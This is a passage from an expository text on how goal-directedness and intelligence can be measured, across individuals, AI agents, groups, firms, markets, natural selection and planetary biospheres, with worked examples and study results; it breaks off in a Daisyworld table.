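Ruling out constant rewards doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a woman loses a game of chess. She may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played perfectly, or had no preference and made those moves out of habit. Watching her play more games would not show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to cover what she would do in every possible position.

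Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that we can't work out what a player wants by choosing the simplest explanation of her moves. An explanation consists of a goal and a way of turning goals into moves. Together these determine her policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy itself. But we can take that description and add "and she wants to make exactly these moves", or "and she doesn't care who wins". This adds only a few words, so the result is about as simple as an explanation can be. We can also reverse both the goal and the competence in any explanation, turning a bad player who wants to win into a good player who wants to lose, while adding almost no length. Simplicity therefore gives us no reason to prefer the sensible explanation, that she wanted to win and made mistakes.

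People understand each other because they assume that others want roughly what people usually want. In the discussion of *Optimization*, one reader finds it interesting that so many possible preferences cause so little trouble in practice. A reply suggests that most things we call optimisers have stable preferences, and that things of the same kind often have similar ones. These assumptions are good for chess players but riskier for an unfamiliar machine. Telling the machine the goal helps only if it adopts that goal.

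### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to attribute goals to a system without first finding them inside it. We take the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and the *physical stance* when we predict it from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. On Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that this helps us predict its behaviour. For example, *Optimization* points out that it is much easier to predict that the chess computer Deep Blue will win than to predict its moves. Imagining that billiard balls want something, however, doesn't help us predict where they will stop, and we usually have to work through every collision.

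*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calculates the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device. A *device* is a rule that connects inputs directly to outputs, while an *agent* pursues a goal, perhaps with occasional mistakes. The two hypotheses start with equal probability, which is then updated using Bayes' rule as the system is observed.

In a simplified version, a robot passes ten junctions that all look the same and turns left or right at each. It reaches a red balloon by the only possible route, which has five left turns and five right turns in no obvious order. It could have been heading for any of four balloons.

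If the robot is an agent heading for the red balloon and we know nothing about how often it makes mistakes, every number of correct turns from 0 to 10 is equally likely. Only one sequence has ten correct turns, so its probability is 1/11. The red balloon is one of four equally likely goals, so the probability under the agent hypothesis is 1/11 × 1/4, or 1/44. (We can ignore the small chance that the robot was heading for another balloon and reached the red one by mistake.) If the robot is a device, it cannot distinguish between junctions, so it has the same fixed but unknown tendency to turn left at each one. Every number of left turns is then equally likely, but 252 different sequences have exactly five, so the probability of this one is 1/11 × 1/252, or 1/2,772. The agent hypothesis is 63 times as likely, and the robot has about a 98% chance of being an agent.

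If the route to the balloon had consisted of ten left turns, its probability would have been 1/11 under the device hypothesis and 1/44 under the agent hypothesis. The robot would then have only a 20% chance of being an agent, although it would have reached the balloon just as reliably.

Orseau and colleagues did similar calculations for a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, and found that the device hypothesis fitted some paths better and the agent hypothesis fitted others. They also discuss some of Dennett's examples. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple. The part of the Go program AlphaGo that suggests moves without looking ahead is purely reactive, but there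 is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards it, because a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer. An observer with AlphaGo's parameters and a fast computer could predict its moves exactly without mentioning winning, though AlphaGo would be no different. The result also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. If only the length of a description counts, a device's description can include a general program for pursuing goals, so describing something as an agent never saves more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising long running times. But this penalty wouldn't count the computation their agents need for planning, so everything might then look like an agent, and they suggest an extra penalty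 on goals to compensate. These adjustments are sensible, but they have to be made before anyone can say how likely a system is to be an agent.

### Changing the consequences of an action

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test that depends less on what the observer finds simple. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

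If someone rewired a heater so that switching it on cooled the room, a person who noticed would stop switching it on when she was cold. A thermostat would keep switching it on as the room got colder, so it fails the test of whether a system changes its behaviour when its actions have different effects. A ball rolling downhill fails too, because it would keep rolling whatever happened at the bottom.

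This is a clear improvement on observing behaviour in a single environment, but the tester has to decide how long the system has to adapt and what counts as part of it. A manufacturer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its manufacturer might pass the test if treated as one system. Similarly, an AI model with fixed parameters may be unable to adapt to some change, though it would have learned a different policy if the change had come before training.

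A reader of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* asks whether gradient descent is an agent under this definition, since it would choose different parameters if they had different effects on the error. Another participant agrees that it is, but finds this too far from the ordinary meaning of the word. He would reserve "agent" for systems that must weigh uncertain outcomes, and so need utilities as well as a ranking of outcomes, whereas gradient descent only has to follow the slope. This distinction is useful, though a third participant objects that a system could also choose between gambles at random.

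The test requires a causal model of the system, a map of what influences what. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that Kenton and colleagues' method first requires someone to label some parts of the model as mechanisms, the rules that govern the other parts. The same mouse in the same maze can count as an agent when the model includes these labels but not when it leaves them out. The method also gives only a yes-or-no answer.

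### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as the degree to which assuming that a system pursues a goal improves predictions of its behaviour. To measure it, they need to predict behaviour from a goal without assuming that only perfect agents have goals. They therefore take the most random policy that achieves each possible level of success, so that they assume nothing about the system except how well it does.

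When there is only one decision, such a policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × U), where U is the expected utility of the action. If β is zero, the policy is completely random, and as β increases, it gets closer to always choosing the best action. The system's *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is

MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [log p(a) − log(1/n)]

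where p(a) is the probability that the policy gave to the action a that the system actually took, and n is the number of actions available. If the system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for all of them before averaging.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives this action a probability of 0.8. Using base-2 logarithms, the average of log p(a) is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72, compared with −1 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give 0.19 and 0.69.)

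Rescaling the utilities doesn't affect the score, because β adjusts to compensate. This avoids one of the problems with using utilities to measure optimisation. But β can be negative, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score 1 bit for the goal of getting it, like the chess player who loses perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. They also mention that we could make the score negative for any system that does worse than random.

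A score also depends on the size of the problem. A mouse that makes one perfect choice between two directions scores 1 bit, and a mouse that makes ten can score 10 bits, because it has had more opportunities to show that it is pursuing something.

If the tester doesn't know the goal, they can calculate MEG for a whole class of goals and take the highest score. The result then depends heavily on the class they choose. If the mouse can care only about whether it gets the cheese, the only goals to consider are getting it, avoiding it and being indifferent. If the mouse can care about its own movements, any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because one possible goal is to make exactly those movements. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would not be very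 informative. But if the class leaves out what a system cares about, the system's score may be misleadingly low.

They tested the measure, MEG, in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid in which an agent has to reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff, while the wind sometimes blows it an extra square towards the edge. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to a region extending up to four squares along two edges, and calculated MEG for an optimal policy each time, using natural logarithms. When the goal was treated as unknown, they used a neural network to search for the goal that best predicted the behaviour.

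| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual goal | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The scores for the actual goal were lower when the goal was larger, because more policies do well on an easy goal, so doing well is weaker evidence of pursuing it. The scores for the unknown goal stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the goal region, so it looked as though its goal were only those squares, and the search found a goal that predicted the behaviour better than the one the policy was optimal for. There may be a better one still, because the search gives only a lower limit on the best possible score. This probably explains why the unknown goal scored lower than the actual one in the first row.

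MEG also doesn't reliably separate means from ends. Suppose a woman's choices affect whether she catches a train only by affecting when she gets to the station. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases, her MEG score will be at least as high for getting to the station at a certain time as for catching the train.

We cannot easily tell whether a mouse wants cheese in general, this piece of cheese or an end to its hunger. The problem is worse with two mice, because one that moves away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell or may be bluffing, and modelling what each mouse thinks about the other soon takes too much computation. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude from problems like these, in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

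Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help identify its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that goals cannot be found inside larger systems, because the networks were very simple and, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge, the program that examined them may have been at fault. Their point about the mouse is stronger, but it shows that a score is relative to the goals the tester considers, and MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this. Such a score can still be useful for predicting what the mouse will do.

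### Pursuing a goal and being able to achieve it

Goal-directedness is not the same as competence, since a beginner may try desperately to win at chess and still lose to a grandmaster who isn't trying very hard. MEG doesn't fully separate the two. A mouse with a blocked nose might go towards the cheese only 80% of the time, and would score 0.28 bits instead of 1, however much it wanted the cheese. In CliffWorld, the score for the actual goal likewise fell from 2.4 for a policy that acted at random 10% of the time to less than 0.01 for one that did so 90% of the time.

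Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) that tries to separate a language model's capabilities from its tendency to use them. The tester first estimates the relevant capabilities in controlled settings, then calculates how well the model could do on the full task if it used them as well as possible. Comparing this with the model's actual performance shows how strongly it tends to use its capabilities for the task.

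Suppose one student could get 90 marks in an exam but gets 45, and another could get 50 and does. The first is more capable, but the second makes fuller use of her ability. To separate effort from competence in this way, we need to know what each student could have scored. If we estimate that from practice tests, we have to assume that both students tried their hardest in them. If the first student held back there too, we would underestimate her ability and overestimate how hard she tried in the exam.

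Recent work on AI agents often combines adopting an objective with achieving it. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports that "AI agent" still has no standard definition. OpenAI, for example, emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises models that direct their own processes and use of tools. One of the paper's five headings for evaluation methods is goal-directed behaviour, meaning the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives. A combined measure is sensible for someone choosing a product, who needs a system that does all three, but a low score would not show whether the system had failed to adopt the objective or had adopted it and failed to achieve it.

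High goal-directedness doesn't imply intelligence. A mouse that always turns towards visible cheese gets the maximum score for that problem, but so would a very simple machine that did the same. Before calling either one intelligent, we would want to know how it copes with harder problems and different goals.

### Is natural selection intelligent?

Natural selection is the hardest of the five cases to classify. The table applies each of the criteria to it.

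| Criterion | Is natural selection an optimiser or an agent? |
|---|---|
| Flint's optimising system | An optimising system, where different ancestors evolve similar forms in similar environments |
| Dennett's intentional stance | An agent to the extent that asking what a trait is for helps us predict it |
| Orseau and colleagues' comparison | Unclear, because "copy with errors and keep what reproduces" and "maximise reproduction" are both short |
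| Kenton and colleagues' test | An agent if the policy is the population's traits, but not if it is the rule of mutation and selection |
| MacDermott and colleagues' MEG | Close to zero for which mutations occur, higher for which ones spread |

The last two answers depend on which part of the process we treat as making the decisions. If snow stopped falling in the Arctic, white fur would no longer hide an animal, and the population would probably become darker over many generations. Its traits would adapt to the change in their consequences. But the rule that produced the new traits would not change, and mutations for dark fur would be no more likely just because they had become useful.

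Sometimes natural selection doesn't have a consistent direction. *Optimization* notes that one version of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. Male side-blotched lizards, for example, have three throat colours, each with a mating strategy that does well against one of the others. While a population is in such a cycle, it has no ranking to climb, so we can't describe it as optimising.

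Yudkowsky accepts that natural selection is an optimisation process but thinks it is a very stupid one. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) uses standard results from population genetics to show how slow it is. A new mutation that increases reproduction by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the population. In a population of 100,000, a mutation that does spread takes about 768 generations on average to do so. Natural selection also has no foresight. An engineer can plan two changes that are useful only together, but natural selection does not favour the first change for its possible future usefulness.

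The biologists Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry argued in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016) that selection also changes how genes interact as an organism grows, which influences how later mutations affect the body. Suppose that for thousands of generations, conditions have sometimes favoured longer legs and sometimes shorter ones, but always legs of equal length. Selection will favour gene interactions that make the legs grow together. A random mutation that lengthens one leg is then likely to lengthen the other too, so more of the variation that mutations produce is useful.

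Watson and Szathmáry point out that selection can change gene interactions in the same way, mathematically, that a simple neural network learns which things go together. In computer simulations, populations that had evolved in several environments could quickly return to forms that had worked before, and could also combine parts of those forms in new ways. Random mutations in these populations had non-random effects on the organism.

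The two arguments are compatible. What a population has learned in this way helps it only if the future resembles the past in the right respects, but this is also true of a neural network, and we don't usually say that a network needs foresight to learn. However, natural selection cannot consider the consequences of an option without trying it. A person can reject a bad bridge design on paper, while natural selection can eliminate a bad trait only after some organism has it. Evolution probably has some intelligence if intelligence means learning from experience, though it learns extremely slowly, but it has none if intelligence requires planning.

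Biologists could measure this kind of learning by putting populations with different evolutionary histories into an unfamiliar environment and counting the generations each one takes to adapt. They would first have to decide what counts as adapting. Reproduction is the obvious choice, but it would be a goal the biologists had chosen, since natural selection works the same way whether or not anyone thinks of reproduction as success.

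## Whether groups, firms and markets have measurable intelligence

A tester can treat a team, a company or a market as one system and give it a score, but first has to decide what counts as part of the system and which actions are its own. If a hospital's doctors rely on an outside laboratory and a diagnostic program, the hospital's success rate may partly reflect how well those two perform. If a doctor breaks the hospital's rules and prescribes the wrong drug, it is unclear whether the hospital made the mistake. Psychologists mostly avoid these problems by putting a few people in a room and asking them for a single answer.

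The tester also needs something to compare the group with. Suppose three friends answer true-or-false questions by majority vote. Ann is right 90% of the time, and Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is right 79% of the time, which is better than the average member (70%) but worse than Ann. The friends could also divide the questions among themselves. If one person takes as long to answer a question as the team does, the three could answer 300 questions separately in the time the team answers 100, and get 210 right instead of 79.

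### The collective intelligence factor

In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues looked for a general factor in groups' scores, as Spearman had in schoolchildren's. Their two studies involved 699 people. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Each group then played draughts against a computer, to test whether its earlier scores predicted its performance on a different task.

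Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with a mean correlation of 0.28 between tasks. The first factor, which the researchers called *c*, accounted for 43% of the variance, and the next factor accounted for 18%. A group's *c* score had a correlation of 0.52 with its result at draughts, compared with only 0.18 for its members' average intelligence score and 0.13 for its most intelligent member's score.

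In the second study, which used 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44% of the variance. For the final test, the groups designed buildings under a set of rules, and c again predicted the results better than the members' intelligence did. Woolley and colleagues then combined the two studies to see what c was related to.

| Feature of the group | Correlation with c |
|---|---|
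| Average intelligence of members | 0.15 |
| Intelligence of the highest-scoring member | 0.19 |
| Average social sensitivity | 0.26 |
| Proportion of women | 0.23 |
| Unevenness of speaking turns | −0.41 |

In the test of social sensitivity, people look at photographs of eyes and judge what the person pictured is feeling. Women did better on it, which seems to explain most of the correlation between c and the proportion of women in a group. The figure for speaking turns comes from a subset of groups whose members wore electronic badges. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

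Group performance correlates only weakly with members' average intelligence, probably in part because averages vary less than individual scores. Among 63 people who did the design task alone, intelligence correlated with performance at 0.33. Among groups, the correlation with average intelligence was 0.18. In randomly formed groups of three, the spread of the averages is about 58% of the spread among individuals. If intelligence helped groups exactly as much as it helped individuals, and everything else varied as much as before, the correlation would fall from 0.33 to about 0.20.

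### Critics and replies

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six samples and concluded that the general factor of group performance, c, explains little of the variance on many group tasks. Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, collected loadings from eight samples. In one of these, Woolley's first study, c accounts for about 53% of the variance in visual puzzles but only 10% in brainstorming. The average over all eight samples is 30%, well below the 50% that some statisticians recommend. However, the general factor also explained an average of 30% of the variance in an individual IQ test that 85 people took in one of these studies, so this threshold would count against g, the general factor in individuals, too.

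Crede and Howardson also suspected that some groups had hardly tried. Such groups do badly at everything, so a few of them can produce positive correlations between unrelated tasks. In their reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) argue that the data do not support this explanation. The 2010 finding that motivation did not predict c is some evidence for their view.

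The more serious challenge came from *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2016), which reported three studies with 312 people. It also found a large first factor, but concluded that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups, as quoted in *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024). When Bates and Gupta combined two of the studies in one statistical model, the figure rose to about 100%. An average correlation of 0.15, as in Woolley's studies, would mean only about 2%. The choice of tasks may explain some of this gap. Several of Bates and Gupta's tasks, such as filling in missing letters, closely resembled items in ordinary IQ tests, and group performance on those may depend more on members' individual abilities. Their model also tried to remove measurement error, which a simple correlation does not.

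In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) responded with much more data, from 5,279 people in 1,356 groups across 22 studies. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.27, and c accounted for 44% of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. How the group worked together was the best predictor of c, followed by members' individual skill and then the group's composition. This is a more moderate position than the 2010 paper's because members' skill now clearly matters.

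All 22 studies came from the same research team, and Rowe and colleagues criticise the analysis for leaving out studies by others. The omission matters because, in Rowe's review of 19 samples, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators to reproduce c succeeded, whereas every attempt by independent researchers failed partly or completely. Bates and Gupta's counts as a partial failure because they found a factor but attributed it to IQ. In another of the failures, 86 groups worked together online on tasks such as brainstorming, college admissions and planning a shopping trip, and only half the correlations between their scores were positive. The tasks may explain the result, since nobody had shown that they measured mental ability reliably.

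Rowe's review also compared how well c and members' average IQ predict a group's performance on later tasks. The correlation was 0.26 for c across eight samples (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40) and 0.06 for average IQ across five. However, three earlier reviews of a larger literature put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28. These figures make it hard to claim that c is the better predictor, though they don't show that IQ is, because the tasks differed.

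Hardly anyone disputes that groups' scores tend to be positively correlated. In Rowe and colleagues' review, 163 of the 171 correlations were positive. Researchers disagree about whether c is anything more than members' intelligence, and whether there is only one factor. In the 2024 study, 29 groups of students took a new set of tests, and two factors fitted their scores better than one, though the sample was very small. Other researchers have found a single factor for logical and numerical puzzles but several for planning, creative work and conflicts of interest. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) now favour a hierarchy with three factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, based on the same 1,356 groups. An independent team could make progress by forming some groups of people with high IQs and others of people with low IQs, because random assignment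 produces only small differences between groups.

### Groups of programs

A tester can run the same programs alone and as a group any number of times. Halmes (2013), in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence*, proposed a framework for such tests. He represents each program by a curve giving its chance of solving a problem of a given difficulty, and combines the programs' answers by voting. The group also has to divide its members among several problems, so it can do badly even if every member is capable.

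Group size can greatly affect how often a majority vote is right. If each program is right 60% of the time and they make independent mistakes, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Adding a fourth program does not improve on three if a coin toss settles ties. If each program is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right 2% of the time. If 100 of the programs copy the other one, the group is no better than a single program.

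In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) compared groups of programs with their members working alone. They drew on the universal tests that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had designed for individual subjects. In related experiments, programs that could perceive little of their surroundings sometimes did much better when they could communicate. Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2022) measured intelligence per member and found that some cooperating groups scored significantly higher than others.

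Dividing a group's total reward by its number of members stops the group from scoring well just because it is large, but it also penalises adding useful members. Suppose four programs earn a total reward of 2.0, or 0.5 each. If a fifth raises the total to 2.2, the score per member falls to 0.44.

When a group is made up of language models, the number of members matters less than how much computation they use. Ten copies of a model discussing a question may use more than ten times as much computation as one copy answering it. A fair comparison gives one copy the same amount of computation, which it can use by reasoning for longer or by answering many times and choosing the most common answer. In 2025, Hangfan Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of debate between models on nine benchmarks. Debate often did no better than these simple alternatives, even when it used much more computation.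 Combining different models worked better than using copies of one, which makes sense because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

Later that year, Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, giving them the same tools and similar text budgets. On a financial analysis benchmark, teams with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On a planning benchmark, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Financial analysis divides easily into parts, such as revenue and costs, which different agents can work on at once. In the planning tasks, each step depended on the previous one, so teams used much of their text budget communicating. Whether such a team is more intelligent than its members therefore depends on how much weight each kind of task gets.

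### Firms

In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross described companies as very old, very slow AIs. On this view, superhuman agents have existed for centuries. A large company can design an airliner, which no single person could do, and it can pursue an objective for longer than anyone lives.

People can produce far more by working together. Adam Smith reported in 1776 that ten men in a pin factory made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each, while a man working alone could not have made 20. By these figures, the factory was at least 240 times as productive as the same men working separately. But Smith attributed this to practice, machines and the time saved by not switching between jobs, none of which required any worker, or the factory as a whole, to be especially good at solving problems.

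A company's strength is mostly breadth. Its engineers, lawyers and accountants can work at the same time, and together they know far more than any one of them. But the company may still be unable to solve a problem that requires someone to understand many difficult ideas together. In 1999, more than 50,000 people played chess against Garry Kasparov, voting on each move with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after 62 moves, though he said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd played far better than its average member, but adding more average players would probably not have helped it much.

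Companies have better ways than voting to combine people's ideas, and they can also build machines. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match. If the computer counts as part of the company, IBM was better at chess than any person. Otherwise, IBM was only good at building chess computers. The case for superhuman companies therefore depends partly on whether we count their machines as part of them.

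### Arrow's theorem and group goals

Scoring a company also requires a goal. Combining the goals of its owners can fail to produce one, even if each owner knows exactly what they want. Suppose three partners in a bakery are deciding whether to buy an oven, open a second shop or repay a loan.

| Partner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Oven | Shop | Loan |
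| Bob | Shop | Loan | Oven |
| Chloe | Loan | Oven | Shop |

Alice and Chloe prefer the oven to the shop, Alice and Bob prefer the shop to repaying the loan, and Bob and Chloe prefer repaying the loan to the oven. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the bakery has no ranking of outcomes and a tester can't calculate its optimisation power. The decision depends on the order of voting. If the partners choose between the oven and the shop first, and then between the winner and the loan, they repay the loan. Starting with a different pair leads to a different decision.

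The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the problem is not confined to majority voting. The standard version of his theorem applies to any finite group of two or more people ranking at least three options. It considers rules for turning their rankings into a group ranking, and asks for these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The group ranking covers all the options and is consistent, so if the group ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
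- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No member is a dictator, whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions. Groups can still have goals, because they can give up one of the conditions. A company with a single owner can adopt the owner's goal. If the bakers were choosing between small, medium and large loans, and each liked a loan less the further it was from their favourite size, majority voting would give a consistent ranking. They could also add up how strongly each felt about each option, but this requires a way to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's, which rankings don't provide.

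A tester could ignore the partners' goals and score the bakery by its profit, as many investors would. Profit would give a clear ranking, but it might not measure what the partners were trying to do. If all three wanted to close early and see their children, a low profit would be poor evidence that they ran the bakery badly.

### Markets

The best argument for the intelligence of markets comes from Friedrich Hayek's 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. Hayek imagines that tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin, although most of them don't know why it has become expensive. The information needed to decide who should cut back is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns details that no central planner could collect, but the price lets each person respond to what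 others know.

Halmes compares markets to a contest at a fair in which about 800 people guessed the weight of an ox. The statistician Francis Galton found that the median guess was within 0.8% of the true weight. Halmes argues that traders' errors cancel out in the same way, so that the market price reflects an asset's intrinsic value. This goes too far, because traders watch one another and can all make the same mistake, as happens in a bubble. There is also no direct measurement of intrinsic value to compare with the market price, whereas Galton could check the crowd's answer against the ox's actual weight.

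Even if prices summarised everyone's knowledge perfectly, the market would have no ranking of outcomes of its own. Under ideal conditions, trade continues until nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Many outcomes meet this standard, including some in which one person owns almost everything, and which one a market reaches depends on what people owned at the start. Prices also depend on what people can pay, so a rich man may get a medicine for his cat that a poor woman needs for her son.

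A market can still have a measurable score if someone gives it a goal. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, so a tester can compare the prices with the outcomes and score the market as a forecaster.

Halmes describes another example, in which paint booths in a factory bid for trucks. The aim is to finish all the trucks as soon as possible, and changing colour takes extra time. A booth's bid, slightly simplified, is

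w × (1 + C × e) / T

where w is the truck's priority and T is the time the booth would need to paint it. e is 1 if the last truck in the booth's queue is the same colour and 0 otherwise, and C sets how much a matching colour counts. Suppose a red truck has a priority of 1. One booth has a red truck last in its queue and would need 20 minutes, while another has a blue one and would need 15. With C set to 1, the first booth bids 0.10 and the second bids 0.067, so the first gets the truck. With C set to 0.2, the first bids only 0.06 and the second gets it.

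An algorithm modelled on how ants divide up their work beat this market. Halmes thinks such markets often do worse than other methods because each participant pursues its own interests instead of cooperating. The two methods can be compared because they share a goal, which is to finish the factory's trucks sooner. To compare two national economies in the same way, a tester would first have to decide what an economy is supposed to achieve.

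## Whether a biosphere or planet can be intelligent

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, define *planetary intelligence* as knowledge that living things acquire collectively and apply across the whole planet, as part of how its air, water, rock and life work together. Their nearest present-day example is the response to CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. People found out that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer and changed what their industries did. The researchers call this only a beginning, because individuals and governments still made the decisions locally. They think a benevolent dictator who ran the planet well would arguably not count either, for the same reason.

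A group can know more than any of its members, as an ant colony does. Walker explains in *Planetary Intelligence* (2022) that no single ant can visit every possible nest site, but a colony can choose a good one by combining what many ants have seen. Frank and colleagues ask whether something similar could happen across a planet, even one without people.

### Five properties and four stages

They propose five properties that a planet with this kind of intelligence should have.

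| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Emergence | Life as a whole does things that we could not predict from separate organisms |
| Information flow on networks | Information passes through the links between living things and the air, water and rock |
| Semantic information | Some of this information has meaning for life, such as where to find food |
| Complex adaptive system | Many partly independent parts create a global pattern, which then changes how the parts behave |
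| Self-production (autopoiesis) | The system keeps making the things and conditions it needs to continue |

Oxygen illustrates several of them. On a lifeless planet, oxygen levels may rise and fall, but nothing uses the change as a signal. On Earth, living things respond to changes in oxygen, and their responses affect oxygen levels. Oxygen from photosynthesis also formed the ozone layer, which Frank and colleagues tentatively compare to a cell's membrane. They also cite the network of fungi that connects tree roots and may direct nutrients to stressed parts of a forest. The ecologist Justine Karst and two colleagues argued in 2023 that the evidence for this in real forests was much weaker than popular accounts suggest.

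Frank and colleagues describe four stages of a planet's history. In an *immature biosphere*, such as the early Earth's, microbes exist but have little effect on the planet. In a *mature biosphere*, life strongly influences the air and oceans, as it has on Earth since oxygen built up about 2.5 billion years ago. Today's Earth has an *immature technosphere*, in which technology changes the planet mostly by accident. In a *mature technosphere*, a civilisation would deliberately keep its technology within limits the planet can sustain.

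They also claim that today's Earth has less planetary intelligence than a mature biosphere without technology. People have built global networks for moving goods, energy and information, but the same activity is damaging the conditions civilisation depends on, so the planet does worse on self-production. "There is intelligence on Earth, but there isn't planetary intelligence," Frank says in the University of Rochester's *Can a planet have a mind of its own?*, which calls the work a thought experiment.

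The paper's bar chart of the five properties at different stages shows how the researchers think a planet might develop, but nobody measured the properties. The line introducing their magazine article, *Is Earth Smart?* (Frank, Walker and Grinspoon, 2022), is therefore misleading: "We came up with a way to measure the intelligence of entire planets." Even with real measurements, the ranking would depend on how the properties were weighted, since technology may have increased the flow of information while reducing self-production.

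The paper contains one number that we could estimate. It multiplies the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide by emissions per person and by the largest population the planet can support, then divides by the natural birth rate and by the temperature change that civilisation can tolerate. If the result is above 1, the civilisation is changing the climate faster than the planet's own processes do. The number is useful for judging sustainability, but it doesn't measure intelligence, because halving the population a planet can support would halve the number without making the inhabitants more intelligent.

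Later work has mostly used the idea of planetary intelligence to recommend what people should do. Walker argues that companies should aim for "artificial global intelligence" instead of artificial general intelligence, because threats such as climate change operate on larger scales than any person or government. *Planetary Intelligence: Space Industries, Renewable Energy, and the Technosphere* (2026) uses "planetary intelligence" to mean information from and about the Earth, which is closer to what an intelligence agency collects than to an ability.

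### From Vernadsky to Daisyworld

The geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky argued in 1926 that all living things together form a *biosphere*, which uses the sun's energy to transform the Earth's surface. He later wrote about a *noosphere*, from the Greek for mind, created by collective thought. He believed that even microbes contributed some collective cognition, but that this cognition hardly affected the planet until people developed science and industry.

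In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis proposed the *Gaia hypothesis*, that life helps keep the Earth habitable. In one proposed mechanism, algae in warm seas release more of a gas that helps clouds form, and the clouds cool the sea. Critics objected that the hypothesis seemed to give the planet a purpose.

Andrew Watson and Lovelock replied in 1983 with Daisyworld, a model of an imaginary planet whose star gradually gets brighter. The only plants are black daisies, which absorb more light than bare ground, and white daisies, which reflect more. Both grow best at the same temperature and compete for the same space. When the star is dim, black daisies spread because they are warmer, and they warm the planet. When the star is bright, white daisies do better because they stay cooler, and they cool the planet.

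We can work through an example using the equations in *Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024). Suppose daisies grow best at 22.5°C, don't grow below 5°C or above 40°C, and have a death rate equal to 30% of their maximum growth rate. Black daisies reflect 25% of the light, bare ground 50% and white daisies 75%, and a black patch is always about 10°C warmer than a white one.

If both populations are steady, they must be growing equally fast, because they have the same death rate. Black patches must therefore be about 5°C above the best temperature for growth and white patches about 5°C below it. As the star gets brighter, these local temperatures stay the same and only the mix of daisies changes. The table shows the two ends of the range in which both kinds can survive and a point between them.

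| Starlight | Black daisies | White daisies | Planet's temperature | Temperature without daisies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
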